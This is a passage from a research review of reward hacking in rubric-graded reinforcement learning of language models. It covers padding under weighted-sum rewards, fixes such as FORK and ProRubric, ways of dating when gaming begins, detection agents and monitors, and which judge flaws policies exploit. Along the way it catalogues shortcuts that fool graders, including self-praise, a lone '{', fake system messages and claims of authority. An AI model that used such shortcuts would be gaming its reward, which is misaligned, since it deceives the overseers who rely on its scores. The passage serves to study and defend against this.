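This evidence is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt across checkpoints, answers that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). But these quantities all grew during training, so they would correlate even if none caused the others. All the training rubrics favoured inclusion, so the runs can't show how a different balance would have changed the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause and suggest reweighting the criteria as a test.

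*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran that test on the same medical prompts with the same base model. GPT-5.4 compared each trained policy with the base model, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for judging without a rubric.

| Training reward | Wins against base model | Rubric coverage | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, untrained | — | 22.6 | 2,432 |
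| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 35.7 | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 36.4 | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6 | 8,457 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5 | 3,533 |

The two general criteria, which required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, did not help much, and neither did the extra weight on absence criteria. In one example from the weighted-sum run, the policy answers a question about allergies, signs off as "Qwen", and then answers the same question several more times.

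FORK, Ryu and colleagues' own method, charges for every unneeded sentence. A grader divides the answer into sentences and decides which ones are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. The share that pass is the answer's precision $P$. With $C$ for coverage, the usual rubric score, the reward is

$$\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

Suppose 10 of an answer's 20 sentences pass and its coverage is 0.40, so the reward is 0.44. The policy then adds 20 more sentences, but only one of them passes, and coverage rises to 0.45. A weighted sum would reward the addition, but FORK's reward falls to 0.34.

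These results count against the simplest version of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rebalancing the existing criteria would solve the problem. They support the broader idea that the reward lacks a penalty for unneeded or false material. Each absence criterion in a rubric covers one particular fault, so most padding goes unpenalized however heavily those criteria are weighted.

### Cheap points for a missed decision

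*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this problem to the way the reward adds up the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a correct decision to send a patient to hospital may earn no more than a reminder to drink water. The decision requires clinical reasoning and the reminder is easy to add, so a policy that gets the decision wrong can recover the points with advice nobody asked for.

In the medical runs described earlier, training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised coverage of HealthBench's rubrics but more than halved appropriateness, the score on physicians' held-out criteria. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case.

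The experimenters then varied the training one element at a time. Each trained row in the table is an average over three seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
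| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

**Length.** Halving the limit barely changed appropriateness, but the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different model family, also found that appropriateness fell. It ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main evaluation judge (rank correlation 0.84).

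The policy learns little from the weighted sum under a strong KL penalty of 0.04. ProRubric worked well with a weak penalty of 0.01, reaching 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. The experimenters had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points at 0.04, but it led by 4.3.

**Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.** The experimenters also trained the model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each of which had the highest rubric score of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's, so training on rubric-selected answers is not inherently harmful. But picking the best of six answers optimises the score far less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning do. This control therefore doesn't show that addition causes the harm.

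Tripling the weight of the critical criteria, which were about an eighth of the total, didn't help either. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, this would have given the critical ones about 38% of the positive weight, still leaving most of the reward for criteria that were easier to satisfy.

Only the changes to how the criteria combine made a substantial difference while the policy kept learning. Putting the unchanged criteria into groups that count only if every member holds recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. To see why grouping changes the incentive, let $p_j$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $j$, and assume that these probabilities are independent. If group $k$ has weight $w_k$ and all the groups together have weight $W$, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at the rate

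$$\frac{w_k}{W}\prod_{j\neq i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Take a group of four criteria, each worth 1 point. Under a sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 1 point. In the group, it adds 4 points if the other three are certain to hold, but only half a point on average if each has a 50% chance.

However, the grouped condition changes the judge's task as well as the arithmetic. The judge returns one verdict per group instead of one per criterion, so it may grade more strictly or focus more on the answer as a whole. A cleaner test would collect a separate verdict for each criterion, exactly as in the weighted-sum run, and combine the verdicts in code.

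The training judge may also have contributed to the damage by giving undeserved credit, so Mahmoud and colleagues' run is a better example of correct grading, although this paper has stronger experiments on causes.

### Testing a reward before training

An experimenter can look for such incentives without training a policy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

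| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only its topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the two effects are additive, a policy could gain about 6 points under the weighted sum by deleting the key advice and naming one extra item. Under ProRubric, the same changes would leave its score unchanged, so even the improved reward does little to protect the most important sentence in the answer.

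Grading the original answers and these five edits takes 1,800 judge calls, fewer than four training steps use in this recipe, so the test is worth running on any new rubric collection.

It is less useful for predicting how much harm training will do. Adding correct but unrequested material earned 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. After training on the weighted sum, appropriateness, measured here with four general criteria, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 7.1 in dialogue and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The experimenters don't know why it rose in writing.

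### How far ProRubric gets

Before training, ProRubric combines the criteria in a checklist into two to five groups. A language model rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group scores zero. For a question about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric reduced 32 criteria to four groups. The group on recognising an emergency scores zero if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

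ProRubric scored 10.8 points higher on appropriateness than the weighted sum without reducing coverage, but it still scored 17.3 points lower than the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B, its appropriateness score was 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum and 62.5 before training. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by adding material for another. The failure clauses had little effect. Without them, appropriateness was 34.5, a difference small enough to be chance.

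Another experiment in the paper helps compare the two explanations. The experimenters added the same criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness with and without this criterion.

| | Without the criterion | With the criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

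The added criterion adds 6 to 8 points and ProRubric adds 9 to 11, whether or not the other is present, so the missing penalty and the summing of separate criteria both seem to contribute. The experimenters don't count the added criterion as part of ProRubric because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test.

Its weight may explain why it helped when Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria didn't. It has the average weight of a ProRubric group, so it makes up between a sixth and a third of the total reward. Two criteria of average weight added to a typical 26-criterion rubric would make up only 7% of the total.

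Other researchers have changed the aggregation in different ways:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the content reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. A rule this strict could leave many groups of rollouts tied at zero. When the ProRubric experimenters merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing item, about two thirds of groups tied.
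- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of how the criteria depend on one another to adjust their scores.
- Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, limit how much any one criterion can separate two answers, because equal weights don't give criteria equal influence when the judge's scores are continuous.

### Attacking the rubric first

A developer can also repair the criteria before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method for this, RubricArmor, in *Rubric Armor*. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, the answer could correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

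Policies trained on these rubrics had the best score in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. They also led on every measure that adjusts for length or style, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the advantage. But even policies trained on the unrepaired rubrics improved on nearly every measure, so the experiment shows that RubricArmor produces better rubrics but doesn't show that it prevents the kind of decline seen in medicine.

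### When the reference judges disagree

The evidence that answers got worse is weakest in science, where the two judges without a rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagreed. Counting only pairs where the judge had a stable preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in just 1.2% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. But GPT-5.6-luna had no stable preference in 134 of the 300 pairs, so it was less decisive than the 90.3% suggests.

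DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own verdicts also depend on what it is asked to judge. When it graded the same answers on four separate criteria, the trained policy's average fell by 12 to 13 points. On the pairs where it preferred the trained policy overall, it rated at most 1% of that policy's answers as free of unneeded material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It apparently gave the extra completeness more weight than the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't.

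About 9 of the 12 to 13 points come from the criterion on unneeded material. Most of the rest comes from answers that adapt less well to the user's situation. The science answers are therefore better described as "more complete and less focused" than as "worse". Whether the change is an improvement depends on the reader.

Results on tests with answer keys partly support treating medicine and science differently. The medical policy's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 62.6, and all three seeds ended below the untrained model. The science policy's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.1 to 44.7, though the score fell for one of its three seeds.

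### Is it only a preference for shorter answers?

Judges grading without a rubric can still be given instructions about length. The judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were told to consider unnecessary length. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges had to grade conciseness and count false claims. One or two false claims earned a 5 for factual correctness, and three or four earned a 3.

Counting errors penalises long answers even when they are as reliable as short ones. Suppose one claim in 20 is false. An answer with 20 claims then has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims has three and gets a 3. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. Length could therefore explain much of the fall in factual correctness. The harm may still be real, since a patient could act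 on any of the three errors.

A preference for brevity can't fully explain these results, though. GPT-5.4 usually preferred the FORK policy to the base model, even though it gave FORK's answers a lower average mark for conciseness (4.49 compared with 5.58). ProRubric's answers were longer than those from the weighted-sum run with half the length limit, yet they scored nearly 10 points higher for appropriateness. In medicine, the physicians' criteria provide further evidence of harm, although some of them also penalise verbosity.

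Ryu and colleagues repeated their comparison with different judging instructions, but left out the weighted-sum policy, the one needed to test this concern. An experimenter could test it on saved answers by removing every mention of length from the judges' instructions and asking for the share of false claims instead of the number. Another model could delete the repeated and unneeded sentences from the trained policy's answers without adding anything. If judges still preferred the base model's answers to these shortened ones, the remaining content would be worse too. If the preference disappeared, the policy would still have the knowledge to answer well, and its answers would be worse mainly because of the sentences it adds.

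## Finding the step at which gaming begins

An experimenter who wants to stop a run in time, or to test a warning signal, needs to know when gaming began, but a single run can have several plausible starting steps. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three planted flaws. By step 40, the model had exploited a flaw on at least one problem. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Beigi, Jin and Huang put the start of sustained gaming at about step 164, the first of two consecutive checkpoints where at least 25% of answers gamed the tests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sets the threshold at half of the answers, which would give a later step for this run.

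Noise is the other reason to fix a rule in advance. Suppose the true gap between two scores stays at 0.05, but each step's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 100 steps, the measured gap will almost certainly exceed 0.08 at least once. Averaging each step with its four nearest neighbours reduces the chance of such a false crossing to about 4%.

### CHERRL's rule

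CHERRL logs the clean reward and the planted bonus separately at every step, so Wang and colleagues can date gaming more finely than most experimenters. Their rule has five steps:

1. Calculate $G(t)$, the average difference between the reward and the clean reward at training step $t$.
2. Calculate $M(t)$, the percentage of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. An answer is top-scoring if its reward, including any bonus, is at least 0.99. A fixed set of text patterns identifies the shortcut, and steps with fewer than 20 top-scoring answers don't count.
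3. Average each signal over the five steps from $t-2$ to $t+2$.
4. Find the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds:

$$t_{g,m} = \min\{t : \tilde G(t) \ge g \ \text{ and } \ \tilde M(t) \ge m\}$$

5. Repeat this for the 12 combinations of $g$ = 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and $m$ = 15, 20, 25 or 30. The onset is the most frequent of the 12 results, or the earliest of them if there is a tie. The interval runs from the earliest result to the latest.

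With a bonus of 0.5, the gap reaches the three thresholds when 16%, 20% and 24% of all answers earn the bonus. A laboratory that changes the bonus should change the thresholds in proportion, because a gap of 0.08 requires 27% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0.

The two signals are partly dependent because the bonus helps an answer qualify as top-scoring. An answer with self-praise needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to qualify, while one without it needs 0.99. Suppose 10% of answers contain self-praise, half of all answers have a clean reward of at least 0.49, and 5% reach 0.99. If self-praise is unrelated to quality, about 53% of the top-scoring answers will contain it. $M$ is then far above its strictest threshold, although $G$ is only 0.05. The text patterns are still useful for checking that the second judge gives the bonus for the intended behaviour.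 Selecting the top answers by clean reward would make $M$ more informative.

The rule also doesn't check whether the clean reward has stopped rising. It identifies when a shortcut spreads, which may be before or after the answers start getting worse.

### Six onsets and their intervals

| Run | Onset | Interval | Width (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| HealthBench, word choice | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
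| VerInstruct, word choice | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |

In five of the six runs, the onset is the earliest of the 12 results, and in the sixth it is only one step later. The tie-break probably explains this. If the gap is always the last signal to reach its threshold, each gap threshold produces the same result four times, whatever the value of $m$. The three results then tie, and the rule picks the earliest. The same happens if $M$ is always last. The reported onset is therefore close to what the most lenient thresholds would give on their own, not to the middle of the plausible range.

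This matters most for the format run, where the policy adopted the rigid structure slowly. The shortcut's frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whereas in the HealthBench word-choice run it rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On a curve as flat as the format run's, a slightly stricter threshold moves the estimated start by dozens of steps. The long interval accurately describes a gradual change, and choosing any single step as the start would be somewhat arbitrary. The 46-step interval in the VerInstruct word-choice run arose instead because some answers already contained the rewarded words before the habit became stable.

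The intervals don't cover variation between seeds, because all 12 dates come from the same run. Deng and colleagues measured this variation in coding runs, with ten seeds for each of eight recipes. They repeatedly split the ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other, with an average error of 23.5%. That error would be about 21 steps for the HealthBench word-choice run, compared with an interval of 4. Rubric runs may vary less than coding runs, but a single run's onset varies more than a median of five, so I wouldn't treat a difference of 20 or 30 steps between two CHERRL runs as meaningful.

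In a run without a planted bonus, the experimenter has to use a reference judge to date the onset of gaming, and the date can only be as precise as the spacing between checkpoints. Yang and colleagues grade every 20 steps and Mahmoud and colleagues every 25, so averaging over five checkpoints would blur the date across 80 to 100 steps. CHERRL's fixed thresholds wouldn't work either, because the gap in Yang and colleagues' medical run started at 29 points, and a threshold of 12 points would date the onset to step 0. The thresholds would have to apply to the rise in the gap since step 0.

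### Can people see the shortcut?

Wang and colleagues used a blinded audit to check their onset steps. They took 120 answers from four of the runs, with ten per run from before the onset, ten from around it and ten from after it. Five of the paper's authors labelled every answer without knowing its training step, its reward or the other labels. They labelled an answer 0 if the shortcut was absent, 1 if it was weak or occasional, and 2 if it dominated the answer.

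Krippendorff's alpha was 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All five raters gave the same label to 85 of the 120 answers. In 34 of the other 35, the labels differed by only one level.

The audit therefore shows that people who know what to look for can agree on whether an answer contains the shortcut. It doesn't validate the onset steps. That would require the average label to rise around the steps the rule picks, and Wang and colleagues report only how well the labellers agreed, not the average label for each period. Those averages would also be very rough estimates, because each would come from only ten answers. If 20% of answers contained the shortcut, the share in a sample of ten would have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

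High agreement is also easier to reach when most of the sample is clear-cut. Two thirds of these answers came from before or after the transition, when the shortcut was presumably either rare or obvious. Agreement on the 40 answers from around the onset would be more relevant. Publishing the average label for each period would require no further grading, and labelling a few hundred answers at closely spaced steps in one run would test the onset date directly.

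### Dating gaming from the logs alone

Teams usually have logs of the prompts, answers and scores, but no clean reward. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) to estimate the onset from such logs. For each run, the agent receives the training steps, prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards. The experimenters rescale the total rewards so that they are comparable across runs, and withhold the clean reward, the bonus and everything they used to calculate the reference date.

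RHDA is a language model with four groups of tools for reading samples of answers from any step, calculating statistics on words and known judge biases, running its own Python code, and keeping a record of its hypotheses. It usually starts by comparing answers from the beginning, middle and end of the run. Once it identifies a possible habit, it measures how common that habit is at several steps, finds the region where it becomes more common, and samples that region more densely. It then reports an estimated onset with supporting examples, or raises no alert if no hypothesis holds up.

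In one HealthBench trace, the agent noticed the closing phrase "feel free", measured its frequency across the run and chose step 91 as the start of gaming, which exactly matched the reference. A development version of the agent, using a different model, compared only the first and last checkpoints of another run. It correctly recognised gaming but placed the start at step 631, the end of the run, when the true transition was near step 116.

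Wang and colleagues compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using four models. They also tested two simpler monitors, which judge three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and can't compare steps. The table shows how many steps after (+) or before (−) the reference onset each estimate was. VI stands for VerInstruct and HB for HealthBench.

| Detector | VI self-praise | VI words | HB words | HB tone | VI format | HB self-praise | Total error |
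| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | +4 | +16 | −5 | +7 | +82 | −6 | 120 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | +11 | +41 | −15 | +15 | +84 | −1 | 167 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | +12 | +104 | +5 | +23 | +40 | +14 | 198 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | −15 | +102 | +2 | 0 | +136 | −14 | 269 |
| Claude Code, Opus | −8 | +35 | +19 | +22 | −180 | −10 | 274 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | +12 | +34 | +9 | +33 | +30 | −302 | 420 |
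| Monitor | −146 | +53 | missed | missed | −18 | missed | 217 in three runs |
| Monitor with scores | −188 | +74 | missed | missed | −38 | missed | 300 in three runs |

RHDA has the lowest total error, at 120 steps, and 82 of those come from the format run. Its estimate for that run, step 383, lies well inside the interval, so much of the error comes from the choice of reference step. If the reference were the midpoint of each interval, RHDA would still lead, with a total error of about 38 steps against about 150 for Claude Code's best result.

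The monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, even when given the scores. A friendly offer of help at the end of an answer looks normal on its own, and only a comparison with earlier answers shows that nearly every answer now ends with one. The monitors' fixed schedule also limits their precision, since 16 evenly spaced samples in a 631-step run are about 42 steps apart.

### How strong is the evidence for the agent?

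The fairest comparison is between RHDA and Claude Code, a general-purpose tool, when both use Qwen3.5-plus. RHDA's total error was 78 steps lower, but this advantage depends on one run, VerInstruct word-choice, where RHDA was 88 steps closer. Over the other five runs combined, Claude Code was 10 steps closer.

That run is also the one most likely to favour RHDA. The shortcut was repeating "empower" and related words, which a word-statistics tool should find easily. The failed development trace, which ended at step 631, came from this run, so the agent's designers had already seen an earlier version fail on it. Wang and colleagues built both the detector and the testbed, and the planted biases are of well-known types. The agent may therefore not score as well on a shortcut that its designers didn't anticipate, though none of this means that it had access to the answers. Another team could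 test this by planting an unusual bias and running the agent with and without its tools for known biases.

A method can estimate the starting step closely and still misdescribe the gaming. In the HealthBench tone run, RHDA was only 7 steps off but described the problem as padding with "meta-commentary" rather than warm closings. Claude Code with Sonnet had a larger total error, but it described that run correctly and gave a recognisable description of the shortcut in the other five. A developer who wants to repair the reward needs the description more than the exact step.

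The largest gap in the evaluation is that it doesn't measure false alarms on clean logs. All six scored runs contain gaming, so a detector that raised an alert for every log would lose no points for doing so. CHERRL includes two runs in which the policy didn't learn the planted shortcut and two controls without a bonus, but Wang and colleagues report no detector results for them. RHDA can finish without raising an alert, but the results don't show how often it would do so when there is no gaming.

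False alarms can be very common. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter monitor on an AI agent's individual attempts at a task. One version flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes, and another flagged 30% and 26%. That monitor is much simpler than RHDA, but the result shows why detection rates alone aren't enough to judge a monitor.

A test would be cheap, since RHDA costs about five cents per log. The experimenter could use the four existing runs without planted gaming, plus the part of each gamed run from well before gaming begins. Even if the agent raised no alerts on these ten logs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so more clean runs would be useful. The experimenter would need to check any alert on a control run, because the policy may have found a real bias in the ordinary judge.

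The evaluation also measures only how well RHDA dates the onset of gaming in hindsight, because RHDA reads the whole log, including the late steps where the shortcut is obvious. To test it as an early warning system, an experimenter could give it the log up to step 50, then up to step 60, and so on, and record how many steps after the onset it first raises an alert.

Signals from the policy may come earlier. Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint a fixed set of gamed programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The share of programs that drew strong answers to all three questions reached 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained gaming. The size of this lead depends on the thresholds for both signals. Like Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap, the method requires the checkpoints, so it can't be applied to logs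 alone.

### Auditing a run by hand

RHDA's successful traces suggest a procedure that people can follow without the agent. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting three kinds of evidence: a baseline where the shortcut is rare or absent, a range of steps where it becomes more common, and later steps where it persists and still earns reward.

The auditor first compares high-scoring answers from early and late in the run and writes down any new habits. A script or a reader then counts how often each habit appears in, say, 50 answers from every fiftieth step, including step 0. In a run of 600 steps, that is 650 answers.

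Automated summaries help engineers choose what to read. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits in which engineers looked for large clusters of answers with exactly the same score, which often meant that the policy was giving a constant answer. They also checked the three best sessions in each training environment and confirmed every finding in the raw logs. They repeated the audits every one to three days during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reports regular audits throughout training, since a policy may discover shortcuts that earlier screening missed.

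If the habit appears in 4% of answers at step 150 and 40% at step 200, the auditor samples 50 answers at every fifth step between them, which adds nine checkpoints and 450 answers. With 50 answers, a share of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, which is precise enough for a rise this sharp. More checkpoints won't help much if the rise is slow, because distinguishing 20% from 25% takes more than 500 answers at each of the two steps. In that case, the auditor would do better to report a wide interval.

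The auditor then checks that the habit remains common at later steps and that it still raises the reward. A higher average score for answers with the habit isn't sufficient evidence, because those answers may also be better in other ways. Comparing answers that are otherwise similar gives better evidence. OpenAI used such a comparison to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the company had its coding agent compare training outputs with and without the creature words.

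According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company then removed that reward signal and filtered the words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and goblins appeared more often in its outputs than in GPT-5.4's.

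## Which flaws a policy finds, and how soon

In CHERRL, gaming began between step 68 and step 478 in six settings and never began in two others, even though all eight offered the same bonus of 0.5. Wang and colleagues trace the differences to whether a shortcut tends to occur in good answers. Lyu and colleagues look instead at how often a policy produces a shortcut and how often the judge accepts it. Deng and colleagues find that the rest of the training recipe also matters, and that repeated runs of the same recipe differ.

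### Shortcuts that occur in good answers

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability (how soon gaming begins) from its exploitability (how fast the shortcut spreads afterwards). They expect a policy to discover a shortcut sooner if it already occurs in good answers, because training that reinforces those answers also reinforces the shortcut.

They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as good if its clean reward exceeds 0.5. If $p_1$ is the share of good answers that contain the shortcut and $p_0$ is the share of other answers that do, then

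$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Suppose 20% of good answers and 32% of other answers contain self-praise. The odds are 0.25 and 0.47, so the odds ratio is 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the shortcut is equally common in both groups.

| Run | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, word choice | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, word choice | 1.09 | 116 |
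| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, a lower ratio always goes with a later onset. If the ratio were unrelated to timing, both sets of three runs would fall in this order one time in 36. But self-praise comes last on both datasets, so the two sets aren't really independent. No ratio is much above 1, so the runs can't show whether a shortcut found mainly in good answers takes hold sooner. At most, they show that one found mainly in poor answers takes hold later.

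The odds ratio also doesn't reflect how common a shortcut is, which may matter more. In the self-praise example, suppose half of all answers are good, with a clean reward of 0.7, and the others have a clean reward of 0.3. Self-praising answers then score only about 0.06 lower on average, which is small compared with a bonus of 0.5. That difference is unlikely to delay gaming by almost 400 steps. A low starting frequency could cause such a delay, but the paper doesn't report how often the untrained policy used each shortcut.

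Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with other bonus sizes.

| Bonus | Format: odds ratio | Format: onset | Word choice: odds ratio | Word choice: onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

They conclude that lower ratios go with later onsets at every bonus size, but in their data this holds only at 0.5. At 0.3 and 1.0, the format shortcut has both the higher ratio and the later onset. When the ratios are computed from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, this is true at all three sizes. The two settings use different datasets, which may explain the mismatch, but if so, the comparison can't support their conclusion either.

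A larger bonus sped up the word-choice shortcut, which reached 20% of top-scoring answers at step 139 with the smallest bonus, step 93 with the middle one and step 80 with the largest. The format shortcut reached 20% at nearly the same step with all three (171, 171 and 169). Its earlier onset with a larger bonus therefore probably comes from the dating rule, which dates onset by a fixed reward gap. Fewer gamed answers are needed to produce that gap when each one earns more.

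The evidence on exploitability comes mostly from the format run, in which the shortcut spread far more slowly than in the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the format is hard to write. When they asked the untrained policy directly for each behaviour, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other behaviours in 95% to 100%.

That is plausible, but a policy that can produce the format two-thirds of the time when asked is far from its limit when only 30% of its top-scoring answers use it. The growth may also be slow because something other than the bonus is spreading the format. The format shortcut reached 30% at step 311 or 312 with all three bonuses, even though the largest was more than three times the smallest. The control run's logs would show whether three-part answers became more common there too.

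### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce a shortcut only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply a shortcut's propensity (how often the policy produces it before training) by the judge's false-positive rate for it. Multiplying by the number of answers per step gives the expected number of rewarded shortcuts per step, which they call exposure. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, 1% of them consist of the words "Thought process:", and the judge accepts this 80% of the time. The exposure is

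$$256 \times 0.01 \times 0.8 \approx 2$$

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produces any of the 14 known patterns unprompted; they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every one would reward about eight in a 300-step run, whereas the patterns that took over had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards before their onset. It's therefore unsurprising that the three control runs showed no exploitation.

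To raise the propensities, the team first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by shortcuts. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each percentage once. A given judge accepts each pattern equally often in all three versions, so any change in which pattern dominates must come from propensity or chance.

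The 36 main runs were 33 with seeded policies and the three controls. Policies exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two. In five of the 12, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from. But it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three seeds and the original model with only one.

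The 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would. Ten further runs, for which Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, are more convincing. In six of them, the policy had learned only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of its fine-tuning data. The team chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate pointed to the other. The table shows one of the two seeds for each pair.

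| Pattern | Propensity | Judge accepts | Exposure | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 33–117 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | — | 50 |
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 44–153 | 60 |
| Claimed proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | — | none |
| Claimed proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 45–158 | 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | — | none |

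The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs, and each onset fell inside the predicted window. The windows are wide, though, and every onset came earlier than the central estimate, at 62% to 73% of its value. In the other four runs, a rule that rejected one pattern simulated a repaired judge. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

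The timing predictions come from a curve fitted to the main runs: onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03. For the example above, with an exposure of 2, the predicted onset is near step 134, with a 90% window from about step 72 to step 250.

Exposure predicts only which pattern wins first. In three of the four low-dose runs where the winner had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern later replaced it. Once nearly every answer uses the first pattern, GRPO compares new answers mostly with others that use it, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still spread. The false-positive rate may matter more in longer runs, provided the policy hasn't already stopped producing the pattern with the higher rate.

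### Why only hard prompts led to gaming

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of maths problems, one hard and one easy. The untrained policy solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy problem in five to seven. Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems but in none of the 12 on easy ones, even though exposure reached 9.4 in the easy runs.

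If a judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

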